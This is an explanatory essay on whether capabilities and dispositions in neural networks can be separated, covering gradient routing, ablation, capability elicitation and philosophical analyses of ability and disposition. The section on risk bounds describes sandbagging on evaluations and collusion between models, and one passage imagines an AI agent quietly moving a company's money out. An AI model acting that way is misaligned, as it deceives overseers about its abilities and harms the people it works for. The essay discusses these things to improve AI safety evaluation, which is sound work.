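# Capabilities and Dispositions in Neural Networks: Can Training Methods Tell Them Apart?

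## What are capabilities and dispositions, and why separate them in training?

A capability is something a trained neural network can do, and a disposition is something it tends to do. A language model may be able to write a convincing phishing email but decline nearly every request for one, so it seems natural to suppose that either the ability or the tendency could change without the other. Some researchers hope to make AI systems safer by controlling which part of a network learns what. They have had to ask whether capabilities and dispositions can change independently inside the network, and whether that would help them.

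People who test finished systems already use some version of this distinction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks or functions a system can perform, and how competently it performs them, in specific conditions. It defines alignment as a propensity to use those capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. On these definitions, a misaligned system may be as capable as an aligned one. Testers usually call a disposition that they measure a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which offers a set of such tests, informally draws much the same distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do.

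A tester can distinguish a capability from a disposition using only a network's inputs and outputs. Removing the disposition while keeping the capability also requires the two to be in different parts of the network, either already or as a result of training.

### Weights, gradients and removable parts

A neural network turns input numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for pieces of text, into an answer by passing them through layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons. Each connection between two neurons has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the first affects the second. The weights and a few other learned numbers are the network's parameters. Activations are the numbers the neurons produce while the network processes a particular input. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

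Training sets the weights. A developer chooses a loss, which is a score for how badly the network did on an example, and computes its gradient: for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With θ for all the parameters together, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, one update is

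θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

and a training run repeats it an enormous number of times. Nothing in the formula separates ability from tendency. A weight moves if moving it makes the network better at recognising phishing emails and the loss falls as a result. It also moves if the loss falls because the network becomes readier to write them. It may well be the same weight.

Developers train large language models in stages. In pretraining, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, which produces a base model with a broad stock of information. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller and more specific body of data. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that the developers want and penalises ones they don't. Every stage changes the model through gradient updates, and nothing in those updates restricts pretraining to capabilities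 or the later stages to dispositions.

In reinforcement learning, the network serves as a policy, which gives the probability π(a | s) of each possible action a in a situation s. The actions are movements for a robot and next tokens (words or fragments of words) for a language model. Because the policy assigns probabilities, tendencies come in degrees, and a model that "never" does something usually does it too rarely for anyone to have seen it yet.

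An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that a developer adds to a network and trains while the original weights stay frozen. Ablating part of a network means switching it off or deleting it. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) attach a pair of adapters to a language model, train them so that unwanted behaviour collects in one, and ablate that one before deployment. They do this with gradient routing, a training method in which chosen examples can update only chosen parts of the network.

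### The red tile and the blue tile

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the technique of the same name, and an appendix discusses what exactly one should try to confine. Its example is an agent on a grid with a red tile and a blue tile.

Say the agent moves one square per turn, north, south, east or west, and after training it walks to the red tile. Some computation in the network has to find the red tile, and some has to work out the shortest path to it. Suppose the network does the same for blue. It then has two candidate moves, perhaps west for red and east for blue, and something has to settle which of them comes out. The simplest way to write this down is

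π(a | s) = g · p_red(a | s) + (1 − g) · p_blue(a | s)

where p_red puts its probability on moves along the shortest path to the red tile, p_blue does the same for the blue tile, and g is a number between 0 and 1. At g = 0.95 the agent heads for red nearly always. At 0.05 it heads for blue, and the tile-finding and the path-finding are exactly as they were. Nothing guarantees that a real network contains anything like g. The formula is the cleanest case one could hope for.

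Cloud and colleagues define both terms relative to a particular behaviour, which here is going to the red tile. A capability is "processing that is necessary for engaging in the behavior", such as detecting the red tile or computing the path. A disposition is "processing that is not a capability but that determines behavior", where behaviour means a probability distribution over the network's outputs. In the example, the disposition is the step that takes in both paths and returns the moves towards red, represented by g in the formula. They call both definitions informal and add that they knew of no formal definitions of the similar terms used by people who evaluate AI systems.

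These definitions describe processing, whereas a tester defines a disposition as a pattern in the outputs, which can be established without knowing what produces it. For example, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends item response theory, the statistics that psychometricians use to relate a person's ability to the difficulty of a question, to cover propensities as well. It measures four propensities, one of which is almost the same as the grid agent's: a preference between red and blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, which is the habit of pronouncing on matters one knows nothing about. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these propensities led to predictable differences in how well the systems did on tasks. That is decent evidence that tendencies are measurable and have effects of their own, but it doesn't show where in a network they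 are located, or whether they have a particular location at all.

The definitions in the appendix depend on the behaviour in question, so we have to specify a behaviour before we can say whether a group of neurons holds a capability. Suppose the agent also compares the lengths of the two paths and goes to blue when blue is much nearer. An agent can reach the red tile without making this comparison, so the comparison is part of the disposition relative to "go to the red tile". But it is a capability relative to "go to whichever tile is nearer", because that behaviour requires it.

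The word "necessary" also causes a problem. An agent that finds the red tile and computes the path but then stands still has not gone to the red tile, so turning the path into moves seems necessary too. That would make at least part of the choosing step a capability and not a disposition, since a disposition is defined as whatever is left over after the capabilities. Counting only the processing that makes the agent *able* to reach red, if something else made the choice, would avoid this but make the definition circular, because "able" is the word it was supposed to define.

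### What to put in the part that goes

Separating capabilities from dispositions matters in training because people can check only some of what a system does. If a developer penalises the bad behaviour that gets noticed, the system may learn bad behaviour that goes unnoticed, as Ward and colleagues saw in their experiments with reward penalties. Cloud and colleagues propose leaving the reward unchanged and using training to gather the processing behind the bad behaviour into one submodule, which the developer then ablates. They tried this on a small agent with two kinds of destination. Their method doesn't specify whether the submodule should hold the ability to do the bad thing or only the inclination.

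Their appendix has a table of the trouble they expect in each case. In substance it comes to this:

| Target | Confining it during training | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hard, because capabilities are entangled | Easy, since further training is safe |
| Disposition | Easy | Hard, because of distribution shift |

The entries are expectations. Where the table has "easy", Cloud and colleagues write that they speculate it is.

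Capabilities are entangled when the computation for one task depends on the computation for another or overlaps with it. In the grid, most of what the agent needs to reach red, such as keeping track of its position and finding a shortest path, it also needs to reach blue. Deleting all of that would leave the agent unable to reach either, so training would have to delete only what is specific to red, perhaps the detection of the colour. The problem appears even in very simple networks. Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from the list, on five of the ten handwritten digits. It learned a compressed form that could also be used to rebuild the other five with little error, though the network had never trained on them. They grant that removing a capability may in some cases unavoidably damage others,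 and they hope only for a better trade-off between removal and damage than other methods achieve.

If the removal succeeds, the network has an internal description of the grid from which no later layer can work out a route to the red tile. The developer can then freeze the part that produces this description and train new layers on top of it, using any convenient reward. The red-seeking should not return, because the information it would need is missing. Cloud and colleagues compare this with another of their autoencoders, in which they had confined the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the compressed form. A decoder given only the other half produced nearly the same image for every one of those digits. Freezing is presumably essential, because if gradients can still reach the layers that describe the grid, those layers can learn to detect red again.

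A disposition looks like a much smaller target, since it is a single number in the formula above. Cloud and colleagues give cybersecurity as an example of why this is appealing. Security researchers and hackers share many skills, because both need to find flaws in software and understand how an attacker could exploit them, so a network that lost the hacker's skills would make a poor security researcher. Cloud and colleagues expect that training could still confine the disposition for harmful hacking and leave the shared skills where they are, but the appendix has no experiment to support this. Meanwhile, there has been some progress on making capabilities removable. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained language models with modules that can be deleted, including one for cybersecurity. However, that module covers cybersecurity as a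 single domain, so deleting it would presumably remove defensive skills as well as offensive ones.

Deleting a disposition can cause problems immediately. Suppose that during training, a red-seeking module controlled the agent's moves whenever the red tile was close, and a blue-seeking module controlled them only when red was far away. If the developer deletes the red-seeking module, the blue-seeking module must also control the agent's moves near the red tile. Training never corrected its outputs there because they never affected what the agent did. The agent may walk straight to blue, or it may wander in circles. This is an example of distribution shift, in which a network, or here a module, has to handle situations unlike those it trained on.

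Further training could remedy this, but it might also restore the disposition. If ablation changed only g, everything else that red-seeking requires is still in place, so a few updates might push g back up if training still rewards reaching the red tile. Cloud and colleagues therefore rule out ordinary training after a disposition is ablated. The developer can either use the network as it stands, which they call zero-shot ablation, or train it further in a way that avoids reviving the disposition, for instance by using only high-quality labelled data. Ward and colleagues have since found a way to do some of this training in advance. Throughout the main run, they also train the network in its post-ablation form on a separate task that gives no opportunity for the unwanted behaviour, so that the remaining parts have practice in running alone.

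If the table is roughly right, mistaking one target for the other would cause problems. A developer who believed the hacking skills were gone, when only the inclination was, might continue training with an ordinary reward and bring the hacking back. Another might try to remove the inclination but also remove some of the shared skills. That would leave a worse security tool, and the developer might blame distribution shift and try the wrong fix.

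### Whether the distinction is any use

All of this assumes that one can tell a capability from a disposition. In 2025, researchers working on gradient routing outlined plans for "selective modularity", which means training a network so that chosen functions sit in known parts of it. They listed the distinction between capabilities and dispositions among the things they did not yet understand. They were unsure how to turn either term into something they could compute or measure, or whether the distinction would help anyone develop better methods.

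Their loose definitions had changed slightly since 2024. A capability was now the ability, in some circumstances, to exhibit a behaviour, and a disposition was a behavioural tendency. Confining either to part of a network means confining the processing that constitutes the ability or is responsible for the tendency. These definitions start from behaviour and work back to the processing, whereas the appendix had started from the processing. They require a formal account of both terms and an account of how networks represent what the terms refer to.

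It is an open question whether anyone can define capabilities and dispositions well enough for a measurement to show which of them a part of a network carries, and another whether a developer who had that measurement would train the network any differently. A good definition would not settle the second question. The distinction could be real but useless in training, for example if every method that confines a tendency also confines the skills behind it. It could also be useful as a rule of thumb that nobody ever makes precise.

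Whether an agent has a capability depends heavily on what counts as "in some circumstances". An agent that has never gone to the red tile might go there after a hint, on one attempt in a thousand, or after an hour of retraining. It is unclear which of these would show that it could do so all along.

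## When does a model have a capability?

Testers usually apply a generous standard, by which a model can do something if it does so reliably under at least some conditions. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), suggest that this is the working view in machine learning, and they connect it to what philosophers of language call the orthodox account of the word "can". By this standard, an agent that walks to the red tile after a hint already had the capability before the hint, if hints count among the conditions. An agent that gets there once in a thousand attempts lacks the capability because it isn't reliable. Retraining an agent for an hour changes its weights, so any later success belongs, strictly speaking, to a different agent.

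Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and parameters, which together make up a function: a list of tokens goes in, and a score for every possible next token comes out. They treat everything around that function as background conditions, including the prompt, the program that cuts text into tokens and the rule for picking the next token from the scores. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention. The tester also needs a set of queries and a rule for success. For the addition of two-digit numbers, a query is a pair of numbers, and the model succeeds if it outputs their sum. The standard is then

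M can do X ⇔ in some background conditions B, M succeeds at X reliably across the queries

Nothing in it refers to what the model usually does, so it looks like a definition of a capability with no disposition in it.

### Luck, distraction and coincidence

Harding and Sharadin think any account of capability must meet three requirements: reliability, a distinction between competence and performance, and non-coincidence. Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries.

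Reliability matters because Kevin could get a single vase right by luck. The equivalent for models is an imaginary system called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random, with equal probability. UNIFORM has a tiny chance of giving any answer that a language model has given, but it would be silly to conclude that UNIFORM can pass a bar exam. How reliable a model has to be depends on the task. For example, a developer may be concerned if a model produces hate speech in any situation at all.

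Competence is the underlying capacity, and performance is how it shows on a given occasion. Someone who can spot forgeries doesn't lose that ability when the lights are dim. Language models' performance is also extremely sensitive to conditions. Worked examples in the prompt raise their scores, and on one set of abstract puzzles, so did splitting the input into tokens differently. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), drawing on the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf, lists reasons why a model might do worse than its competence would allow: task demands beyond the ability being tested, limits on computation, and interference between mechanisms inside the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example involving a false-belief test, which checks whether someone can work out what another person wrongly believes. A base model may be unable to answer in the required format but still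 assign higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one, which a tester who reads only its answers would miss.

The orthodox analysis accounts for all of this, since it requires only that the model do well in some conditions. But it fails on non-coincidence, because it also counts successes that are coincidental. Kevin might sort every vase correctly because he has already seen them all with their labels on, or because he is sorting by wear and the forgeries happen to be more worn. Similarly, suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is the right answer, but it hasn't added the numbers.

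Real models have done much the same. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but researchers found in 2019 that it relied heavily on shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence follows if it reuses the words of the premise. It did much worse on examples built to defeat the shortcuts. Whether this means BERT lacked a capability depends on which capability one has in mind. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that we need to explain how BERT did so well on the datasets in question, and an internal state that tracks shared words could be part of the explanation. Harding and Sharadin make a similar concession about Kevin: if his trick worked on every possible vase, he would have the ability, by means of a trick. Success can therefore be a coincidence only if the trick would fail in some possible case.

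### Success when the model "tries"

To exclude coincidences, Harding and Sharadin add a condition. In their conditional analysis, a model M can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, M reliably succeeds in doing X across the queries when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X. When that is the best explanation, they say that the model "tries" to do X. They use the word as shorthand, without claiming that models have a will, and they add that their analysis doesn't depend on whether this is really trying.

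They also offer a test for it that needs only inputs and outputs. Write f(x) for the model's output on input x. The output counts as an attempt at X if

- f(x′) ≠ f(x) when x′ differs from x in a way that matters to X
- f(x″) = f(x) when x″ differs from x in a way that doesn't matter to X

For addition, changing 23 to 24 matters, but changing "what is" to "what is the sum of" does not. The model instructed to output 57 fails the first condition, because it would still output 57 when the sum is 58. A model instructed to output a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, because its answer may change when the user writes "plus" instead of "+". An attempt can fail, so a model that answered 56 to the original question and 57 to the altered one would still be trying to add.

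To apply this definition, a tester runs many queries under several sets of background conditions, discards every output that fails a preselected test of whether the model was trying, and scores the rest. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining outputs under any one set of conditions, it has the capability. If very few outputs remain, the verdict is weak.

The behavioural test has limitations, most of which Harding and Sharadin acknowledge. It can't separate two capabilities that would produce the same outputs in all conditions. In tasks such as translation, almost any change to the input matters. The test also suits short answers better than long ones. A model that writes a working program will usually write a slightly different one if the request is reworded, so "the same output" would have to mean something like "a program that does the same thing". Where the test is inadequate,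 Harding and Sharadin suggest looking inside the model to see what it computes.

### Does trying bring a disposition back in?

How often a model tries to do something is a tendency, and so a disposition. The definition of a capability therefore now mentions one. Leaving aside successes by coincidence, the model's overall success rate in conditions B splits into two factors:

P(success | B) = P(tries | B) × P(succeeds | tries, B)

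The first factor is a disposition, and the second is what the conditional analysis counts as the capability. This is close to the formula for the grid agent, with the rate of attempts in place of g.

Harding and Sharadin use the split to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between outputs provide the reward. They argue that, for most capabilities, this training makes the model try less often without changing how often it succeeds when it tries. For example, a hypothetical model that tries to write a phishing email on 90% of requests and succeeds in 80% of its attempts would succeed on 72% of requests. If training cut its attempts to 1% of requests, it would succeed on only 0.8% of requests, even though it would still succeed in 80% of its attempts. The definition makes it possible to state this hypothesis, but whether fine-tuning works this way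 is an empirical question.

So the definition does include a disposition to try, but only in the if-clause. The model need not try often, or at all in ordinary use. The definition is harder to apply when the model never tries under any conditions. Harding and Sharadin imagine feedback training so thorough that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. They think we would want to say that the model had lost the ability. Yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and they are unsure whether that claim is definitely true or false. Their own protocol could not settle the question, because the tester discards non-attempts and would have nothing left to score.

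Philosophers have debated this problem about people for decades. The simple conditional analysis, which goes back at least to Hume, is that someone can do a thing if they would do it if they tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) gives Keith Lehrer's 1968 counterexample of a man with a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but he is unable to choose to. The analysis also wrongly rules out some abilities. A good golfer who misses an easy putt tried and failed, though she surely had the ability to make it.

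Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) propose a repair in *Agentive Modals*. Someone can do X if there is some practically available action such that, if they tried to do *that*, they would do X. The golfer could have made her shot because she could have aimed a little to the right. The man with the phobia can't take a sweet because no action that would lead to his taking one is practically available to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "practically available" sounds a lot like "able", so the theory is incomplete until someone explains the difference. Mandelkern and colleagues accept some circularity because they want to clarify what "able" means, not reduce it to other terms.

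Harding and Sharadin say that they could adopt this repair, and they sketch availability for a model that produces text as the total probability of all the outputs that would count as performing the action. But this is almost exactly the definition of a disposition. If a capability requires availability, then a model that has kept its hacking skills but will never use them lacks the capability, just like a model that has lost those skills. A developer deciding whether further training is safe needs to distinguish these two models, so the repaired definition is worse for this purpose, though closer to ordinary speech. It seems better to leave the conditional as it was, report the rate of attempts separately, and accept that if a model never tries, its behaviour is no evidence of whether it has the capability. Harding and Sharadin also recommend reporting the rate separately when people care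 how often a model will do something.

Some philosophers would say that abilities are themselves dispositions. On Michael Fara's view, to have an ability in certain circumstances is to have a disposition to succeed when one tries in those circumstances. P(succeeds | tries, B) then describes a disposition too, in the broad philosophical sense in which glass is disposed to break. The two factors still differ, because one is a tendency to try and the other is a tendency to succeed when trying. A developer can still ask whether training could change either without the other.

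### Able relative to what?

The definitions so far all leave the range of conditions open. In a 1976 paper on time travel, David Lewis made this openness part of the meaning of "can". *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”* (Garrett, 2026) reconstructs his theory as saying that someone can do a thing relative to certain facts if doing it is compatible with those facts. An English speaker who has never had a Finnish lesson can speak Finnish relative to the facts about her larynx and nervous system, whereas an ape can't relative to the facts about its own. But she can't speak it if the facts also include her lack of training. Similarly, a model might be able to find a bug relative to its weights, but not relative to its weights and a particular prompt.

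Garrett argues that mere compatibility is too weak a condition. Speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learnt it, and also with who happens to be president, which has no bearing on anybody's Finnish. Mandelkern and colleagues make a similar objection using the example of Susie, a small child who wants to take her parent's turn at darts. Hitting the bullseye is compatible with everything about Susie and the board, but she hardly ever hits the board at all, so, as with UNIFORM, it isn't clearly true that she can do it.

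Susie can do things she wouldn't do in normal circumstances, so we can't rule out her bullseye by counting only what happens in those circumstances. For example, she can say "The world is everything that is the case", the opening line of a famous work of philosophy, though no small child normally would. Similarly, the rarity of an output in ordinary use is poor evidence that a language model can't produce it on purpose.

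Another example from Mandelkern and colleagues bears on how testers search for prompts. Lizzie faces 100 buttons and can press any of them. The seventh wins a prize, but she doesn't know that. Most people hesitate when asked whether she can win. Mandelkern and colleagues distinguish two readings of the question. On the subjective reading, which depends on what Lizzie knows, it isn't clearly true that she can win. On the objective reading she can, because she only has to press the seventh button. A tester who tries thousands of prompts and keeps the one that works is like a bystander who knows which button wins. The result shows that the model's weights, together with the tester's knowledge, are enough for success. It doesn't show that the model would succeed on its own, or that an ordinary user would find a prompt that works. In the extreme case, the prompt contains the answer. The conditional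 analysis excludes this case because the best explanation of the output is that the model is repeating what it read, but a prompt that gives a broad hint is harder to classify.

Lewis left notes for another theory, which were published after his death. In this theory, someone can do a thing if there is no obstacle to it, where an obstacle is a "robust preventer", something that stops them and would still be there if things were slightly different. This fits language models surprisingly well. Total ignorance of a subject is an obstacle, but a refusal that disappears when the user rewords the request is hardly one. Garrett objects that no robust preventer stops him from sitting and standing at the same time, which he certainly can't do. The larger difficulty for testers is deciding what counts as slightly different. A longer prompt probably counts, and an hour of retraining might.

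The debate is unresolved, but evaluators can work without a resolution as long as they state which differences they allow. James Van Cleve, another critic of Lewis, objected that if ability is always relative to some facts, there is no answer to whether a man menaced by a crocodile can escape, all things considered. Evaluators can accept this consequence and publish the list of facts to which their claims about a model's capabilities are relative.

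### The best score over an allowed set

In practice that list is a set of elicitation methods, where elicitation means any effort to get a model to show what it can do. Let E be the methods that the tester allows, and e(M) the model after the tester has applied method e. The capability of M at X relative to E is then

C(M, X, E) = max over e in E of score(e(M), X)

and a claim that the model "can do X" means that C is above some bar. Unlike the orthodox analysis, the formula lets E include fine-tuning, which on Harding and Sharadin's way of counting produces a new model.

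Suppose a model's task is to find a flaw planted in a short program. In this invented example, it finds the flaw in 3% of programs with a plain prompt, 41% with worked examples in the prompt, and 78% after fine-tuning on 100 cases.

| Allowed methods | Best score | Can it, if the bar is 40%? | Can it, if the bar is 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 3% | No | No |
| Plain prompt, worked examples | 41% | Yes | No |
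| Plain prompt, worked examples, fine-tuning on 100 cases | 78% | Yes | Yes |

The tester starts from the same weights in every row. Two laboratories could run identical experiments, disagree about whether the model can find flaws, and both be right by their own definitions. Adding a method to E can raise the best score but never lower it. An untried method could therefore always overturn a finding that the model cannot find flaws, but not a finding that it can.

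The set also needs a limit on effort. With unlimited data and fine-tuning, a large enough network could learn nearly any task, and C would no longer distinguish between models. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the amount of fine-tuning needed to bring out a capability might measure how hard it is to elicit, and that success after very little fine-tuning is indirect evidence that the original model already had the capability. The 78% figure doesn't show whether 100 cases are few enough to reveal a skill without teaching it.

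The rise from 3% to 41% is ambiguous in a different way, because worked examples could make the model try more often or succeed more often when it tries. Suppose that, given a plain prompt, the model looks for a specific flaw in 5% of the programs, where it is right 60% of the time, and offers general advice about tidy code for the rest. It then scores 3%. If worked examples lead it to look for a flaw in 68% of the programs, and it is still right 60% of the time, it scores about 41%. Alternatively, it may have looked for a flaw every time and got better at finding it with examples to follow. The best score is the same either way, and only a test of whether the model is trying would distinguish the two explanations. Harding and Sharadin think that worked examples work partly by getting the model to attempt the right task, whereas asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed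 at a task it is already attempting.

Taking the maximum score across prompts can also make lucky guessing look like ability. A model that guesses at random on 20 yes-or-no questions has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right with any one prompt. If the tester tries 100 prompts and the guesses are independent, there is about an 88% chance that at least one prompt reaches 15, and the tester might report that this prompt elicits a hidden ability. The tester can avoid this error by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

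Comparisons between models also depend on the set. HELM, a large suite of tests from 2022, uses the same prompt for every model by design, which seems fair. Harding and Sharadin object that the same prompt may hamper one model more than another, as the same dim room would hamper one vase expert more than another. They recommend finding the conditions in which each model does best and comparing those scores. That is right for comparing competence, but the 3% is more useful to someone choosing a product for people who will type plain requests.

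### A bound on risk instead of a definition

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* avoids most of these difficulties by changing what a capability evaluation is for. The essay grants that the word "capabilities" suggests skills rather than propensities, but its author admits not knowing how to distinguish the two precisely. It instead gives a practical definition, in which a capability evaluation sets an upper bound on the score that given models could reach on a chosen measure of risk when deployed in a given way. The essay calls that upper bound a capability.

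The procedure has four steps. The developer first chooses a risk metric, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model inserts into company code each month. The developer then builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one, elicits the model's capability on it, and extrapolates from the proxy to the real metric. Elicitation here means getting an upper bound on how well the model could do on the proxy. Part of it covers what a malicious person could get out of the model, and a team of testers plays that person. The rest covers what the model might do by itself if something in deployment triggers behaviour that the tests did not.

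In the invented example, 78% could be a good upper bound for flaw-finding even if fine-tuning taught the model everything it showed, because an estimate that is too high errs on the side of caution. It also doesn't matter whether the model reasons or remembers, since a memorised recipe for a poison is as dangerous as one worked out from chemistry. Harding and Sharadin's non-coincidence condition is no longer needed, and reliability plays a different role because one success may be enough to do the damage.

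The notion of trying is harder to remove, because the bound fails if the model did worse in the evaluation than it would in deployment, and that can happen if it wasn't trying. Redwood Research concentrates on sandbagging, which is strategic underperformance on a test. Suppose that a developer has ten dangerous tasks, fine-tunes the model on five and tests it on the others. If colluding with other models is one of the test tasks, and the model sandbags only on that task, then the fine-tuning has done nothing to discourage the sandbagging, and the low score doesn't limit how well the model might collude in deployment. Reinforcement learning has a related weakness, because a model could avoid ever exploring a promising strategy, and training would then never reward it. The bound can also fail without sandbagging. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations teaches human methods, and a model's best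 method may be quite different. In one set of research-engineering tests, for example, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants did.

Developers can test an elicitation method by training a model to hide an ability they know it has and seeing whether the method recovers it. This is decent evidence that the method works, but only for abilities that someone has already observed. The disposition that the definition set aside is therefore still one of the main things developers have to rule out.

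The upper bound still looks like the better tool for deciding whether to release a model, but it is much less useful for finding the capability inside the network and removing it. The number describes a model in a deployment, so it can change while the weights stay the same. A perfect filter on the model's outputs would reduce the number of successful backdoors to zero, but as Harding and Sharadin observe of such filters, the model behind it keeps its general ability. A safely high estimate can also mislead a researcher who searches the original weights for the part responsible, because if fine-tuning supplied most of the 78%, that part may never have been there. The upper bound also doesn't distinguish memory from reasoning. This makes sense for assessing risk, but someone choosing what to delete needs the distinction, since deleting a memorised recipe would leave the model's ability to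 reason about chemistry intact.

The best-score definition doesn't locate a capability within the network either. It shows that some allowed method can get the model to succeed, but not which weights matter. Santorio (2025), in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, argues that to say something can do X is to presuppose, roughly, that some state of it is causally sufficient for X. This theory makes no use of agency, so it needs no account of what it is for a model to try. It also gives us the right kind of thing to look for, a state of the model, but the state of the entire network is sufficient for whatever the network does, so sufficiency alone doesn't pick out a part. Cloud and colleagues defined a capability by the processing that is *necessary* for a behaviour. This narrows the search, but it may miss a skill that the network has in two copies, because neither copy is necessary while the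 other works.

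## What makes a behavioural tendency a disposition?

Someone who calls a glass fragile doesn't mean that it is breaking, or that it ever will. They mean, roughly, that it would break if something struck it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed a definition of dispositions along these lines, which philosophers now call the simple conditional analysis:

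x is disposed to do M when S happens ⇔ if S happened, x would do M

On this definition, a language model is disposed to refuse requests for phishing emails if it would refuse when asked for one, even if nobody ever asks. Since models' outputs are partly random, "would" has to mean "would with a certain probability". Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability has the same form, with trying as S and succeeding as M, so any problem with the conditional could affect both definitions.

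### Finks, masks and system prompts

The philosopher C. B. Martin found a counterexample, which David Lewis discusses in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997). A live wire is disposed to carry current when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined attaching a live wire to an "electro-fink", a device that makes the wire dead the instant a conductor touches it. The untouched wire is live, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it. Lewis calls a disposition finkish if testing it would make it vanish. The device can also work in reverse and make a dead wire live on contact, so current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, even though the untouched wire is dead.

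One could object that the device needs time to react, and the wire would carry current until it does. Lewis replies that some responses also take time. If the response is enough current to electrocute someone, an ordinary circuit breaker can stop it partway.

A developer can make a language model's disposition vanish in this way by replacing its weights. A prompt can't, because the weights normally stay fixed while the model answers. Suppose an AI agent with access to a company's accounts would move the money out in small transfers over a week, but its developer would replace the weights after seeing the first transfer. The agent would never complete the theft, so by the simple analysis it isn't disposed to steal the money, even though its original weights contain whatever would have led it to do so. Evaluators also face the opposite problem. If they fine-tune a model to find out what it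 is disposed to do, the fine-tuning may create the tendency they then record.

Lewis's repair starts from a story about a sorcerer who owns a fragile glass. The sorcerer does nothing to it, but he has resolved to cast a spell that would make it unbreakable the moment anything struck it. The glass is exactly like every other glass from the same production line. Lewis assumes that things with the same internal make-up, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions, so the sorcerer's glass must be fragile as well. He therefore refers to the make-up in the definition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's slightly simplified version:

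x is disposed to do M when S happens ⇔ x has an intrinsic property B such that, if S happened and x kept B for long enough, S and B would together cause x to do M

B is the causal basis of the disposition. The agent counts as disposed to steal because it would have completed the theft if it had kept its weights. This definition is more useful than the simple one for removing a disposition, because it refers to something inside the object. However, it doesn't require B to be small or separate from the rest of the object, and in a neural network B might be nearly all the weights. Lewis also points out that different fragile things can have different causal bases. Two models may also have the same tendency for different internal reasons, so researchers who find the part responsible in one model might find nothing like it in the other.

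The repair doesn't handle every counterexample. In Alexander Bird's example, which *Teleological Dispositions* retells, a poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it, but it wouldn't kill someone who took an antidote in time. Similarly, a fragile glass in thick packing wouldn't break when struck, even though it would keep its molecular structure throughout the blow and so meet Lewis's condition about keeping B. Philosophers call the packing a mask.

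A system prompt, which is a set of instructions that a developer places before every conversation, can mask a disposition. Suppose that a model tends to flatter people, and the developer adds a system prompt telling it to be blunt. The model wouldn't praise a user's bad poem, but its weights haven't changed, and the flattery would return if the developer deleted the prompt. A filter that blocks flattering replies would be even more like the packing, since it acts after the network has finished. The system prompt changes the network's activations, so it is more like an antidote, which works inside the body.

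Some philosophers deny that any of these cases refutes the simple analysis. Choi and Gundersen argue that the packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck. It is disposed to break *when struck without packing*, which is a different disposition, and the simple analysis gets both right. On this view, the blunt model isn't disposed to flatter people, though it is disposed to flatter them in the absence of its system prompt. Lewis treats masks similarly, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this fits badly with his treatment of the sorcerer. An identical glass without packing is surely disposed to break when struck, so if dispositions depend only on internal make-up, the packed one must be too. In *Minkish dispositions*, Hájek argues that finks refute the simple analysis of everyday claims like "the wire is live", but not of explicitly stated dispositions, such as the disposition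 to conduct when touched.

For language models, much of this disagreement is about what x refers to. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers cares about the whole system, including the prompt and filters, which isn't disposed to flatter anyone, while a developer who wants to remove the tendency by ablation cares about the weights. Two copies of the same weights have the same dispositions in Lewis's sense, whatever prompts they receive, and a prompt that masks the flattery doesn't remove its basis.

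A mask inside the network would be harder to deal with. Suppose that safety training leaves the processing that produces insults intact but adds other processing that suppresses it. Clarke thinks an object can contain its own mask, so the model would still be disposed to insult people, while Choi thinks it can't, so the model would have lost that disposition. Both would expect the same outputs from the model as it stands, but a developer needs to know about the suppressed processing because damage to whatever suppresses it could bring the insults back.

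Behaviour can also suggest a disposition that isn't there. Lewis imagines a Hater of Styrofoam who tears up any styrofoam dish he hears being struck. A styrofoam dish near him would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, a model may write an insult because a tester asked it to repeat one word for word, and nobody would conclude that it is disposed to insult people. Lewis answers that a fragile thing has to break through a certain direct and standard process. This is a sensible answer for dishes, but nobody has yet described the standard process by which a language model insults someone.

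### Capabilities as dispositions that somebody cares about

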